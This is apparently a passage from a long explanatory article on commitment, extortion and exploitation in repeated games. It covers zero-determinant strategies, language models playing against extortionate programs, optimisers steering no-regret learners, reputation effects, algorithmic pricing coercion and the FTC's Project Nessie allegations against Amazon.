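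*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games (2012)* suggests that extortion may still help cooperation get started. An extortioner among players who always defect earns a payoff of 1, the same as they do, so extortion can spread by chance. Cooperators can then do better than they would among pure defectors.

A single player whose strategy nobody copies, such as one of the programs in the experiments, could still profit from extortion. Hilbe and colleagues note that successful extortioners must either be stubborn or change their strategies more slowly than their opponents.

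### Players who refuse to bend

An extortioner's opponent can also commit to a fixed rule. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for what they call unbending rules, which lower an extortioner's score whenever the extortioner raises the extortion factor. Against such a rule, an extortioner who wants the highest score has to lower the factor towards 1, which means offering an equal split.

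Some generous zero-determinant rules have this property. One is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), under which the user's score falls short of 3 by twice as much as the other player's. The user therefore scores lower than the other player unless both cooperate fully.

If the extortion factor is χ, the extortioner's average score against it is (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

| Extortion factor | Scores if the opponent gives in (extortioner, opponent) | Scores if the opponent is unbending (extortioner, opponent) |
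|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

The extortioner still outscores the unbending player in every row below the first, but its own score falls as it demands more. Holding out also lowers the unbending player's score. Against a factor of 3, it gets 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it would get by giving in, and it recovers the loss only if the extortioner adapts. An extortioner will not adapt if it is no longer following the game, or if it cares more about outscoring its opponent than about its own score. The bonus in the 49-round experiment created players who cared more about outscoring their opponents.

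Which side gives way therefore depends on which one adapts. Chen and Fu also model two players who both learn, but at different speeds. If the unbending player never changes, the extortioner moves towards fairness. If the extortioner never changes, the other player gives in to extortion, as Press and Dyson found. When both learn, the faster learner gains immediately but can give the slower one more influence over the final outcome. Chen and Fu found that even fast learners could enforce cooperation if they stayed partly unbending.

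The extortioner's guarantee of never coming second also depends on the payoffs. It holds here because one player's 5 and the other's 0 add up to more than the players' total of 2 from mutual defection. Pavlov beats every extortioner in an example from Chen and Fu, where mutual defection gives each player 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −3. Both players can then average less than they would from mutual defection, and the extortionate rule multiplies the extortioner's loss instead of their gain.

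### Language models against extortion

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small language models play Hilbe's four types of program, with 50 games of 30 rounds for each type. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-following models.

The students in Hilbe's experiment cooperated about 34 percentage points more with generous programs than with extortionate ones. For the reasoning models, the average gap was 29 points, ranging from 2 for Olmo to 53 for Qwen. These models mostly ended up near mutual defection against extortionate programs. The instruction-following models hardly distinguished between the two kinds of program, and one of them, Llama, cooperated more after the program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

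The reasoning models' refusals don't seem to have been a protest against unfairness. In its written reasoning, Qwen often assumed that the opponent would cooperate with some probability *p*, calculated that defecting would yield an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1 and cooperating 3*p*, and so defected. This calculation is correct for a single round, but it treats *p* as fixed, when an extortioner's probability of cooperating depends on the model's previous move.

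Jung and colleagues then reminded Qwen that the best move for one round may not produce the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 points. They consider this an improvement because people also reciprocate selectively. Judged by payoffs, the improvement is only partial, because Qwen kept cooperating with the generous programs but still quickly stopped cooperating with the extortionate ones, even though continuing would have raised its score with them too.

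These models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so stronger models may respond differently. The games were also half as long as Hilbe's, and people gave in to extortion only in 500-round games in which they knew they were playing a fixed program. A closer test would tell a language model that its opponent is a fixed program and have it play 500 rounds.

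## Constant play against learning algorithms

An algorithm that takes the other player's past moves as given would defect against an extortioner. In many other games, though, the simpler commitment of playing with the same odds in every round works against such an algorithm.

### What a learner regrets

Suppose that two players repeat a game for *T* rounds. In round *t* the learner plays *j*ₜ, the other player plays *i*ₜ, and the learner's payoff is *v*(*i*ₜ, *j*ₜ). The learner's regret, or external regret, is

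Regret = max over *j* of Σₜ *v*(*i*ₜ, *j*) − Σₜ *v*(*i*ₜ, *j*ₜ).

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing its best single move in every round against the same sequence of opposing moves. The second is what it actually earned. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, however the other player behaves.

The obvious algorithm, which always plays the move with the highest total so far, fails this test. An opponent who can predict its moves can make the algorithm earn nothing in every round. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every algorithm that doesn't randomise has the same weakness. The standard remedy is multiplicative weights, which plays move *j* with probability proportional to exp(η*S*ⱼ), where *S*ⱼ is the total that *j* would have earned so far and η sets how fast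 the algorithm learns. This is the quantal response formula from the patrol games, with past totals in place of expected payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has *k* moves, a suitable learning rate keeps its average regret after *T* rounds below 2√(ln *k* / *T*). With two moves, that is about 0.017 after 10,000 rounds.

### Why repeating one mixture works

Deng and colleagues call the learner's opponent the optimiser. They proved that in a long enough game, an optimiser that plays one well-chosen mixture in every round can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value *V* per round. This holds against every no-regret algorithm, and the optimiser doesn't need to know which one it faces. It does need to know the learner's payoffs, and the theorem assumes that the learner has no move that some mixture of its other moves always matches or beats.

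The proof uses the same margin that a leader uses to avoid a tie. The optimiser shifts the Stackelberg mixture slightly, so that the reply it wants from the learner beats every other reply by at least some margin *m*. Each round in which the learner replies differently then adds at least *m* to its regret. A learner whose total regret is *R* therefore gives a different reply in at most *R*/*m* rounds. Since *R* grows more slowly than *T*, the share of such rounds approaches zero as *T* grows.

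In the Up/Down game from the first section, the Stackelberg value is 2.5, and the optimiser approaches it by playing Down slightly more than half the time. Suppose it plays Down with probability 0.5 + *s*. The learner then loses 2*s* whenever it goes Left, so if its average regret is *r*, it goes Left in at most a share *r*/(2*s*) of the rounds. Each of those rounds costs the optimiser 2. Its average payoff is therefore at least

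2.5 − *s* − *r*/*s*,

which is highest when *s* = √*r*. The bound for multiplicative weights gives these figures.

| Rounds | Best share of Down | Optimiser's guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 54% | 2.42 |
| 100,000,000 | 51.3% | 2.47 |

The optimiser would get 1 without commitment, so it can achieve most of the gain in a game of 10,000 rounds, but the last few hundredths take a very long time. The learner also doesn't predict whether the optimiser will keep playing Down, which removes the problem that made just announcing Down worthless.

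An optimiser that isn't bound to a fixed policy might still want to exploit the learner. Once the learner has settled on Right, switching to Up earns the optimiser 3 a round. Suppose the optimiser plays Down for the first half of the game and Up for the second. Right builds a lead of *T*/2 in the learner's records, and Left needs the whole second half to catch up, so the learner stays on Right almost throughout. The optimiser gets 2 a round in the first half and 3 in the second, an average of 2.5, which is the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser can't do better in the long run when the learner has only two moves.

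The same limit applies in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs add up to a fixed number. A no-regret learner does nearly as well as its best single reply to the optimiser's overall mix of moves, so the optimiser can earn at most the minimax value plus the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) describes how an optimiser that knows the learner's update rule can collect a surplus over the minimax value of that order in zero-sum games. With the usual learning rate, the surplus grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a game four times as long yields twice the total surplus but half as much per round.

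### When a planned switch does better

With three moves, the learner can lose much more. Multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely play a move whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Specifically, if a move trails by more than γ*T*, the algorithm plays it with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. An optimiser can exploit such an algorithm because it gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones.

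Deng and colleagues give the following example, except that their bonus in the top left cell shrinks as the game gets longer, while here it is 0.1. The optimiser's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would give it 2. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, and constant play can't earn more.

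Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the move that would have earned the most so far, which is roughly what a mean-based learner does. The last column shows what each of the learner's moves would have earned by the end of each stage.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's earnings | Learner's totals for Left, Middle, Right |
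|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

The learner should go to Middle as soon as the optimiser switches to Bottom. But Middle did so badly in the first half that its total payoff doesn't catch up until the last round, and until then the learner stays on Right, which benefits the optimiser. The optimiser averages 0.9 a round, or 900,000 over a million rounds, so its lead over constant play grows in proportion to the length of the game.

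The optimiser could write out all 1,000 moves beforehand and never look at what the learner does. It beats constant play by predicting how the learner will adapt.

### Learners that resist

By its own standard the learner in this example has nothing to regret. It earned a total of 0, and no single move would have earned more. What it missed is a conditional improvement. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 450 points. Swap regret measures such losses:

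Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ *v*(*i*ₜ, π(*j*ₜ)) − Σₜ *v*(*i*ₜ, *j*ₜ),

where π is any rule that replaces each of the learner's moves with a move of its choice, such as Middle for every Right. A no-swap-regret algorithm is one whose average swap regret shrinks to zero.

Deng and colleagues proved that a learner with low swap regret limits the optimiser to the Stackelberg value per round, however the optimiser varies its play. In the rounds when the learner played Right, for example, Right must have been close to a best response to the optimiser's mix of moves in those rounds, or the learner would have large swap regret. The optimiser therefore did about as well in those rounds as if it had committed to that mix, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same reasoning applies to the rounds when the learner played any other move.

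Against this kind of learner, the planned switch loses the optimiser about 900 points instead of winning the planned 900. Hartline explains that when the learner moves to Right, it starts a fresh record for the rounds in which it plays Right, and Middle soon looks better in that record. The optimiser then gets −2 in most of the remaining rounds. If it had played Top throughout, it would have finished near 0 against either kind of learner. Constant play gives up the chance of a large gain, but the optimiser doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

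Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. Mansour and colleagues showed that if an algorithm can incur a swap regret of *R*, there is a game in which an optimiser earns *R*/2 more than its total Stackelberg value over all rounds. They also found that a learner with private information, such as a buyer who knows what an item is worth to them, needs a stronger safeguard than low swap regret.

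Programmers can convert any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, but the result learns more slowly. For a learner with *N* moves, the standard bounds differ by a factor of √*N*, so an algorithm with 100 moves may need about 100 times as many rounds to bring its average swap regret as low as the original algorithm's average regret. In the meantime, even a small swap regret can let the leader earn well above the Stackelberg value. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the learner loses only a small amount ε by choosing the reply that the leader prefers. If the learner's average swap regret is *r*, the leader can earn up to *r*/ε a round, which is 0.5 when ε is 0.01 and *r* is 0.005.

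### How hard it is to find the best schedule

The profitable schedule is easy to see in the three-move example. For games in general, Deng and colleagues restated the search for the best schedule as a steering problem. The learner's running totals mark its position, each of the optimiser's moves pushes that position in its own direction, and the region containing the position determines the learner's reply. Deng and colleagues left open how to solve this problem.

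Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, any efficient optimiser playing against multiplicative weights will in some games fall short of the best schedule by a fixed amount per round. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The shortfall they proved may be very small, because their proof starts from a travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2, where even finding a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest is hard.

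*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners, and to optimisers that can choose a mixture in each round. The proof uses a game built around a network of linked points. The optimiser first spends rounds "activating" a point, which raises the learner's total for a move that is profitable to the optimiser. It then "harvests" the point by collecting that profit, which lowers the total again. If it activates two linked points, the learner is drawn to an alarm move that earns the optimiser nothing. A good schedule therefore has to find a large set of points with no links between them, which is a famously hard problem.

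Zero-sum games have no such difficulty. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the optimiser plays its best response to the learner's current action probabilities in each round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret.

These are worst-case results. Researchers have found efficient schedules for particular settings such as auctions and contracts, and beating the Stackelberg value is a weaker goal than finding the best schedule. Still, an optimiser can quickly compute the best constant mixture for any two-player game, while the best schedule may be infeasible to compute even if the optimiser knows exactly how the learner works.

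### What the optimiser has to know

An optimiser that plays a constant mixture needs to know the learner's payoffs to choose the mixture, though it doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that the optimiser can't always discover those payoffs by playing. They constructed two games that look the same to the optimiser and differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner will keep it below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games.

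The optimiser can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, it first experiments for a number of rounds that becomes a negligible share of the game as the game gets longer. It then commits to a mixed strategy that leaves a margin for errors in its estimates. This works, for example, if the learner has two moves and always shifts towards the one that is currently better.

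The long memory that lets an informed optimiser exploit a mean-based learner can also slow an uninformed optimiser's experiments. After 10,000 rounds of Down in the Up/Down game, the optimiser would have to play Up for another 10,000 before the learner's play revealed that Left is its better response to Up. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, earlier work found games in which learning the Stackelberg strategy takes exponentially many rounds against mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against no-swap-regret learners.

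In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an accurate simulator of the learner removes this obstacle in a large set of games, because the optimiser can run most of its experiments on the simulator. They also proved that an optimiser relying on a prediction of the learner's payoffs can't in general guarantee itself both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad.

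The guarantee can also fail when there is more than one learner. D'Andrea's *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (2022) gives an example in which two learners each get 1 if they coordinate on either of two conventions and 0 if they don't. The optimiser gets 1 under the second convention and 0 under the first, and it has only one move, so it can't influence them. If the learners start with the first convention, neither has a reason to switch, and the optimiser gets 0 in every round although the Stackelberg value is 1.

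Lowering the target to what the optimiser would get in the learners' worst Nash equilibrium doesn't help. In a variant where that payoff is 0, D'Andrea has the learners cycle through three combinations of moves. The optimiser loses a point in one of them, so it averages −1/3. He did prove a weaker guarantee for learners that meet a slightly stronger no-regret condition, similar to no swap regret. Against them, the optimiser can secure nearly the best payoff it could get by commitment if the learners then played the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

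### Reputation in place of commitment

The learners so far have been algorithms that extrapolate from the past, but a player can also get most of the benefits of commitment against people who reason about what kind of player they face. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) considered a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once, knows the history and cares only about their own round. The opponents think there is some chance, perhaps very small, that the long-lived player is of a type that always plays the single move it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that a patient enough player then earns nearly its payoff from that commitment in every Nash equilibrium, even if it is free to choose any move.

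*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with the Up/Down game. Suppose the column players give a 1% chance to the row player being the type who always plays Down, and the row player imitates that type. A column player goes Left only if they think Down is no more likely than Up. When the row player then plays Down, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the row player is the committed type. Six doublings raise 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%, so at most six column players can go Left. All the others go Right.

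Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the resulting guarantee as

δ^κ *u*\* + (1 − δ^κ) *u*ₘᵢₙ,

where *u*\* is the payoff from commitment, *u*ₘᵢₙ is the worst payoff from the same move, κ is the largest number of opponents who fail to give the desired reply, and δ is the weight that the player puts on each round relative to the one before. In the Up/Down game *u*\* is 2 and *u*ₘᵢₙ is 0. With κ = 6 and δ = 0.99, the row player is sure of at least 1.88, compared with 1 if everybody knows that it isn't committed. If the column players give the committed type only a one-in-a-million chance, κ rises to 19 and the guarantee is still 1.65. But an impatient player with a δ of 0.9 gets a guarantee of only 1.06 even at the original 1%, so building the reputation is hardly worth the trouble.

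These opponents adapt in far fewer rounds than the algorithms because they already suspect the right hypothesis and need only a little evidence for it. The algorithms can adapt without any such suspicion. The 1989 theorem also covers only commitment to a single move, so it gives the row player 2 rather than 2.5. Wolitzky writes that Fudenberg and Levine extended it in 1992 to mixed strategies and to opponents who observe the player's moves imperfectly.

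With imperfect observation, however, the result depends on the opponents knowing what outcomes commitment would produce. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers a firm whose customers see only whether its product turned out well. The firm would earn 2 if it could commit to high effort. Suppose the product turns out well 90% of the time with high effort and 50% with low effort. By Vong's formula, a firm that everybody knows is uncommitted can earn at most 1.75, while a patient firm with a reputation earns nearly 2. But if customers believe a committed firm would succeed 90.1% of the time, the firm can again earn at most 1.75. It cannot achieve that success rate, so with enough data customers conclude that it is not the committed type. An error that leaves the expected rate between 50% and 90% does less harm, because the firm can still match that rate.

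Reputation is also less reliable against a long-lived opponent. A short-lived opponent cares only about what the player will do now, but a long-lived one may worry about what the player will do after it gives way. Wolitzky describes an opponent who suspects that the player will keep to its move only until it gets the reply it wants, and will then turn hostile. The opponent therefore never gives that reply and never finds out whether the suspicion was right. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* covers such cases, but its guarantee is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's.

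Two players who both want a reputation can do badly even if they want the same outcome. In one of Wolitzky's examples, each player gets 1 if both choose a particular move and 0 otherwise, and each might be the type who always chooses that move. In some equilibria, two patient players still earn almost nothing, because each is willing to demonstrate its intentions only for a limited time, and the other can hold out for about as long.

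When opponents see the player's moves only through noise, the player's reputation for commitment eventually fades. Once they are almost certain that the player is committed, one bad result barely changes their minds, so the player gains by cheating now and then. Wolitzky notes that over a long enough time these lapses show the opponents that it was never committed. This doesn't contradict the payoff guarantee, because a player who discounts the future at all earns most of its total payoff before that happens.

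## Pricing software that punishes discounts

A firm that sets prices with software can keep to a fixed rule without first building a reputation, because it seldom reprograms the software. The rule can also respond to a rival's price within minutes. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, argue that a firm with both advantages can push a rival to charge more, even if the rival agrees to nothing and cares only about its current profit. They call this coercion to distinguish it from collusion, in which firms cooperate to keep prices high.

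### Why a fixed price helps the rival more

Von Stackelberg showed that a firm that commits to a high output makes its rival produce less. It is harder for a firm to benefit from committing to a high price, because it loses customers to the rival.

In Brown and MacKay's main example, two firms with no costs sell similar but not identical products. A firm that charges *p* while the other charges *q* sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*q* units, so its most profitable price is (2 + *q*)/3. If the firms set prices at the same time, each charges 1.00 and earns 0.75. If they colluded, each would charge 2.00 and earn 1.00.

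If one firm commits to a price and the other sees it before choosing, the follower raises its own price by only a third of any increase by the leader, so the leader can't go far before it loses too many customers. The leader's best price is 1.14, and the follower charges 1.05. The leader's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.76, while the follower's rises to 0.82, because it benefits from the leader's higher price and also undercuts it. Economists call this a second-mover advantage.

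### A rule that reacts faster than the rival

Brown and MacKay divide time into periods, each as long as the rival has to wait between price changes. The fast firm's software sets an opening price for each period and then responds to the rival's price.

The speed parameter, α, is the share of the period that remains once the fast firm has replied. If the rival can change its price every hour and the fast firm every 15 minutes, α is 3/4. The commitment parameter is βγ, where γ is the probability that the firm can't reprogram its software at the start of the next period, and β is the weight it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. If γ is 0.9, a rule lasts ten periods on average.

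The fast firm picks a target price *a*\* for itself and a target *b*\* for the rival. As long as the rival charges *b*\*, the software charges *a*\*. If the rival charges any other price *b*, the software switches to the fast firm's best response, *R*(*b*). Writing π for the rival's profit, given its own price and then the fast firm's, the rival will accept the target only if

π(*b*\*, *a*\*) ≥ (1 − α) π(*b*, *a*\*) + α π(*b*, *R*(*b*)) for every other price *b*.

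The right-hand side is what the rival would earn by charging a different price. The rival faces the fast firm's opening price for the first part of the period and the fast firm's reply for the rest. A faster reply leaves less time for a discount to attract customers.

The table gives the outcomes in the example. "Speed" means an instant reply (α = 1), and "commitment" means a very patient firm whose rule is effectively permanent (βγ close to 1).

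| | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Commitment only** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **Speed only** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| **Both** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| **Full collusion** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the fast firm has both advantages and the rival cuts its price from 2.15 to 2.00. If the fast firm stayed at 1.93, the discount would raise the rival's profit from 0.76 to 0.93. But the software immediately drops the fast firm's price to 1.33, and the rival earns only 0.33. The rival's best alternative is to cut its price to 1.14, which earns it the same 0.76 as it earned at 2.15, so it gains nothing from a discount.

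A fixed price can't do this because it stays the same whatever the rival charges. If the fast firm committed to a fixed price of 1.93, the rival would charge 1.31 and earn 1.29, while the fast firm would earn only 0.40.

Customers can end up worse off than under collusion. The fast firm wants the rival to charge more than 2.00 because some of the customers the rival loses will buy from the fast firm instead. The two firms sell 0.98 units in total, compared with 1.00 under collusion and 1.50 when they choose simultaneously.

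A slower response also works, but it gives the fast firm a smaller share of the profit. At an α of 3/4, the rival could earn 0.89 by discounting from the targets in the table, because it would keep the extra customers for the first quarter of each period. The fast firm therefore has to choose targets that leave the rival more profit. Brown and MacKay find that, with full commitment, the two firms earn the same when α is about 0.4, and the fast firm earns more than its share of the collusive profit when α is above about 0.5.

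The effect also weakens slowly as the number of competitors grows. One fast firm facing ten slower rivals can still push prices 18% above what they would be if all the firms set prices simultaneously.

### What the firm commits to

The fast firm needs to commit to not undercutting a rival that doesn't discount. When the rival charges 2.15, the fast firm could charge 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21, and a rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. The fast firm doesn't need to commit to punishing a discount, because cutting its own price is already its best response.

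Coercion is much less dangerous here than throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. If the rival refuses and charges 1.14, the fast firm responds with a price of 1.05 and earns 0.82, which is still more than the 0.75 it would earn if both firms set prices simultaneously.

However, the rival earns 0.76 whether it obeys or refuses, so by refusing it can lower the fast firm's profit by 0.39 at no cost to itself. The followers who punished greedy leaders in von Stackelberg's duopoly had to give up a little profit to do so. The fast firm can make refusal costly by choosing targets that give the rival 0.80 if it obeys, which would lower the fast firm's own profit by only about 0.03.

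Brown and MacKay show that coercion can still be an equilibrium if the rival cares about future profits, although other equilibria then become possible. At the original targets, such a rival has a better reason to refuse than the victim of extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, because it loses no profit by refusing. Any chance that the fast firm will reprogram its software with a better offer therefore makes refusing worthwhile.

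The fast firm can also threaten to punish the rival more harshly than its best response would. Suppose its software responds to any discount by cutting its own price to zero, the cost of making the product. The rival could then earn at most 0.33 by refusing, and the fast firm could choose targets that earn it about 1.49. But if the rival refused anyway, the fast firm would earn nothing instead of 0.82. The harsher rule is better for the fast firm only if the probability of refusal is below about 25%. The firm also needs commitment to carry out the threat, as a driver in Chicken does.

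A milder rule is to match whatever the rival charges. If the software matches instantly, the rival knows that both prices will always be equal, so it chooses the price that is best for both firms, 2.00. A price-matching policy can produce the same prices as a cartel.

### A rival that watches only its own profits

The rival has to know about the target price of 2.15 in advance, because it would not get there by raising its price in small steps from 1.14. Its profit would fall along the way, to only 0.23 at a price of 2.10, and it would lower its price again.

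Brown and MacKay therefore give the fast firm a smoother rule for a rival that uses gradient learning. This rival compares its last two prices and the profits from each, then moves its price in the direction that seems more profitable. It doesn't need to know that the fast firm exists. If both firms set prices simultaneously and learned this way, they would both end up charging 1.00.

The smoother rule sets the fast firm's price at a constant proportion of its rival's. With instant replies, the best proportion in the example is about 92%. The rival then earns 0.71 if it charges 1.00, 0.83 at 1.40, 0.87 at 1.73 and 0.85 at 2.00. The rival therefore raises its price to 1.73 and keeps it there, while the fast firm charges 1.60 and earns 1.07. The rule raises both prices by more than half in this example, even though a firm that always undercuts its rival by about 8% might seem to be competing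 hard.

In one of Brown and MacKay's simulations, where α is 0.7, the rival reaches the target after about 20 periods. Random changes in demand don't alter the average outcome. The rival learns quickly because the software replies before the rival has measured its profit. The profit it measures after trying a new price therefore includes the effect of the reply, which the rival mistakes for its customers' reaction.

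### High prices without threats

Researchers first worried about pricing algorithms that learn to threaten each other. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which two copies of an algorithm learned to answer price cuts with much larger ones, which kept prices high. Banning software that makes such threats would be a natural remedy.

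*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proved that preventing software from punishing discounts would not be enough to stop sellers from raising prices. One seller commits to a no-regret learning algorithm, and a second seller then chooses how to price against it. The second seller can raise prices by drawing its own price from the same probability distribution each round. An optimiser can use a similar fixed strategy against a no-regret learner in other games.

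Suppose the two sellers offer identical products and have no costs, and each customer buys from the cheaper seller but will pay at most $10. Ordinary competition would drive the price close to zero. Now suppose the second seller instead sets its price at random, with a 3.68/*p* chance of charging more than any price *p* from $3.68 up to $10, and a 37% chance of charging exactly $10. If the learner charges *p* in that range, it sells with probability 3.68/*p*, so it earns an average of $3.68 per customer whichever price it chooses. A slight change to the second seller's odds then makes a price just below $10 the most profitable for the learner.

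The learner now sells only when the second seller draws $10, because the second seller is cheaper the rest of the time. On average, each seller earns about $3.68 and customers pay about $7.36. The second seller's odds never depend on what the learner charges, so that seller is not threatening the learner.

Aaron Roth, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". Hartline discusses requiring sellers to use the kinds of no-regret algorithm that lead to competitive prices. The second seller in the example would violate that requirement, since it could have earned nearly $10 by always charging slightly less than the learner. The requirement would have to cover every seller, because a seller that doesn't comply can exploit one that does.

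Later work found high prices without a threat or a leader. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) found them among firms that each estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, ignoring their competitors. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), prices rose when the same learning agents kept meeting, even if they couldn't see each other's prices. These cases matter to regulators, but nobody in them gains from commitment.

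Other studies deal more directly with commitment. According to Brown and MacKay, Lamba and Zhuk (2026) show that firms can sustain high prices by committing to algorithms that take turns setting prices. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) finds that a firm can benefit from software that learns slowly. Such software keeps prices high for longer, because learning to undercut too quickly also speeds up the rival's price cuts. This is compatible with Brown and MacKay's finding that speed benefits a firm, because their fast firm responds quickly to the rival's price but doesn't change its rule.

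Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants played a repeated pricing game several times. In the first game, prices were higher among participants who could delegate their decisions to an algorithm than among those who couldn't. But participants without an algorithm raised their prices as they gained experience, and by the last game theirs were the highest.

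### Evidence from shops and petrol stations

Firms often differ in how quickly they change prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) found that of five large online retailers, two changed prices within the hour, one daily and two weekly. One software company sells a basic version that updates prices hourly and a premium version that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. A firm using the premium version would have an α of 0.975 against a rival using the basic one.

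There is less evidence of commitment. Vendors advertise that firms can "set it and forget it", and Brown and MacKay say that firms seldom update their pricing rules. They also cite Musolff's finding that independent sellers on Amazon keep to their rules to some degree. Some of these rules undercut a rival until the price gets low and then raise it again. None of this shows that a firm couldn't change its rule if a rival refused to cooperate.

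In the best-known field study, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that German petrol stations changed their prices more often and charged more after adopting pricing algorithms. In the 2020 working paper, adoption raised margins by 9% on average at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

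In German markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had. This result counts against the coercion model, in which one fast firm is enough to raise prices, and better supports the view that algorithms weaken competition when rival firms both use them. Still, a single adopter might not have known how to use its advantage, or its software might not have been much faster than the other station's manager.

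A study by David Byrne and colleagues fits the model better. A legal settlement prevented one petrol retailer from quickly observing and reacting to its rivals' prices, while the rivals kept that ability. According to Brown and MacKay, the study found that this asymmetry raised prices. The study isolates the effect of speed better than the German one because the settlement imposed the difference, but it doesn't show whether the faster retailers had committed to a rule. Even without commitment, the model predicts a modest rise in prices, to 1.05 and 1.14 in the example.

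### Amazon and Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies. The FTC alleges that a secret algorithm called Project Nessie identified products for which Amazon predicted that other online stores would follow its price increases (quoted in Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*). The FTC says Amazon used the algorithm to extract more than $1 billion.

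If the allegation is true, Nessie shows prediction but not commitment. A store whose software automatically matches Amazon's price follows a fixed rule, and Amazon would be the adaptive player who exploits it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Nessie returned a raised price to its normal level if competitors didn't follow. A committed leader would have kept the price high or punished the stores that stayed low.

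Amazon denies wrongdoing. A spokesman said in 2023 that Nessie was meant to stop the company's price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon had scrapped it years earlier because it didn't work as intended. Amazon called the lawsuit "wrong on the facts and the law" and said the practices it challenged had lowered prices and increased choice.

The FTC also says that Amazon estimated it could detect price changes on thousands of popular products almost anywhere online within hours, and that it reacts to them automatically. The automatic reaction, unlike the speed of detection, could be a commitment if Amazon kept the same rule for long enough and its competitors understood it. If Amazon matched their prices, competitors would gain little from a discount, as in Brown and MacKay's price-matching example.

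The allegation that most resembles a commitment concerns Amazon's treatment of sellers whose products are cheaper on other sites, and is separate from Nessie. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that, until 2019, Amazon's contracts prohibited sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified a seller's offer from the Buy Box, a critical route to sales on its site, when it finds a lower price on another site. The FTC and the states suing with it claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

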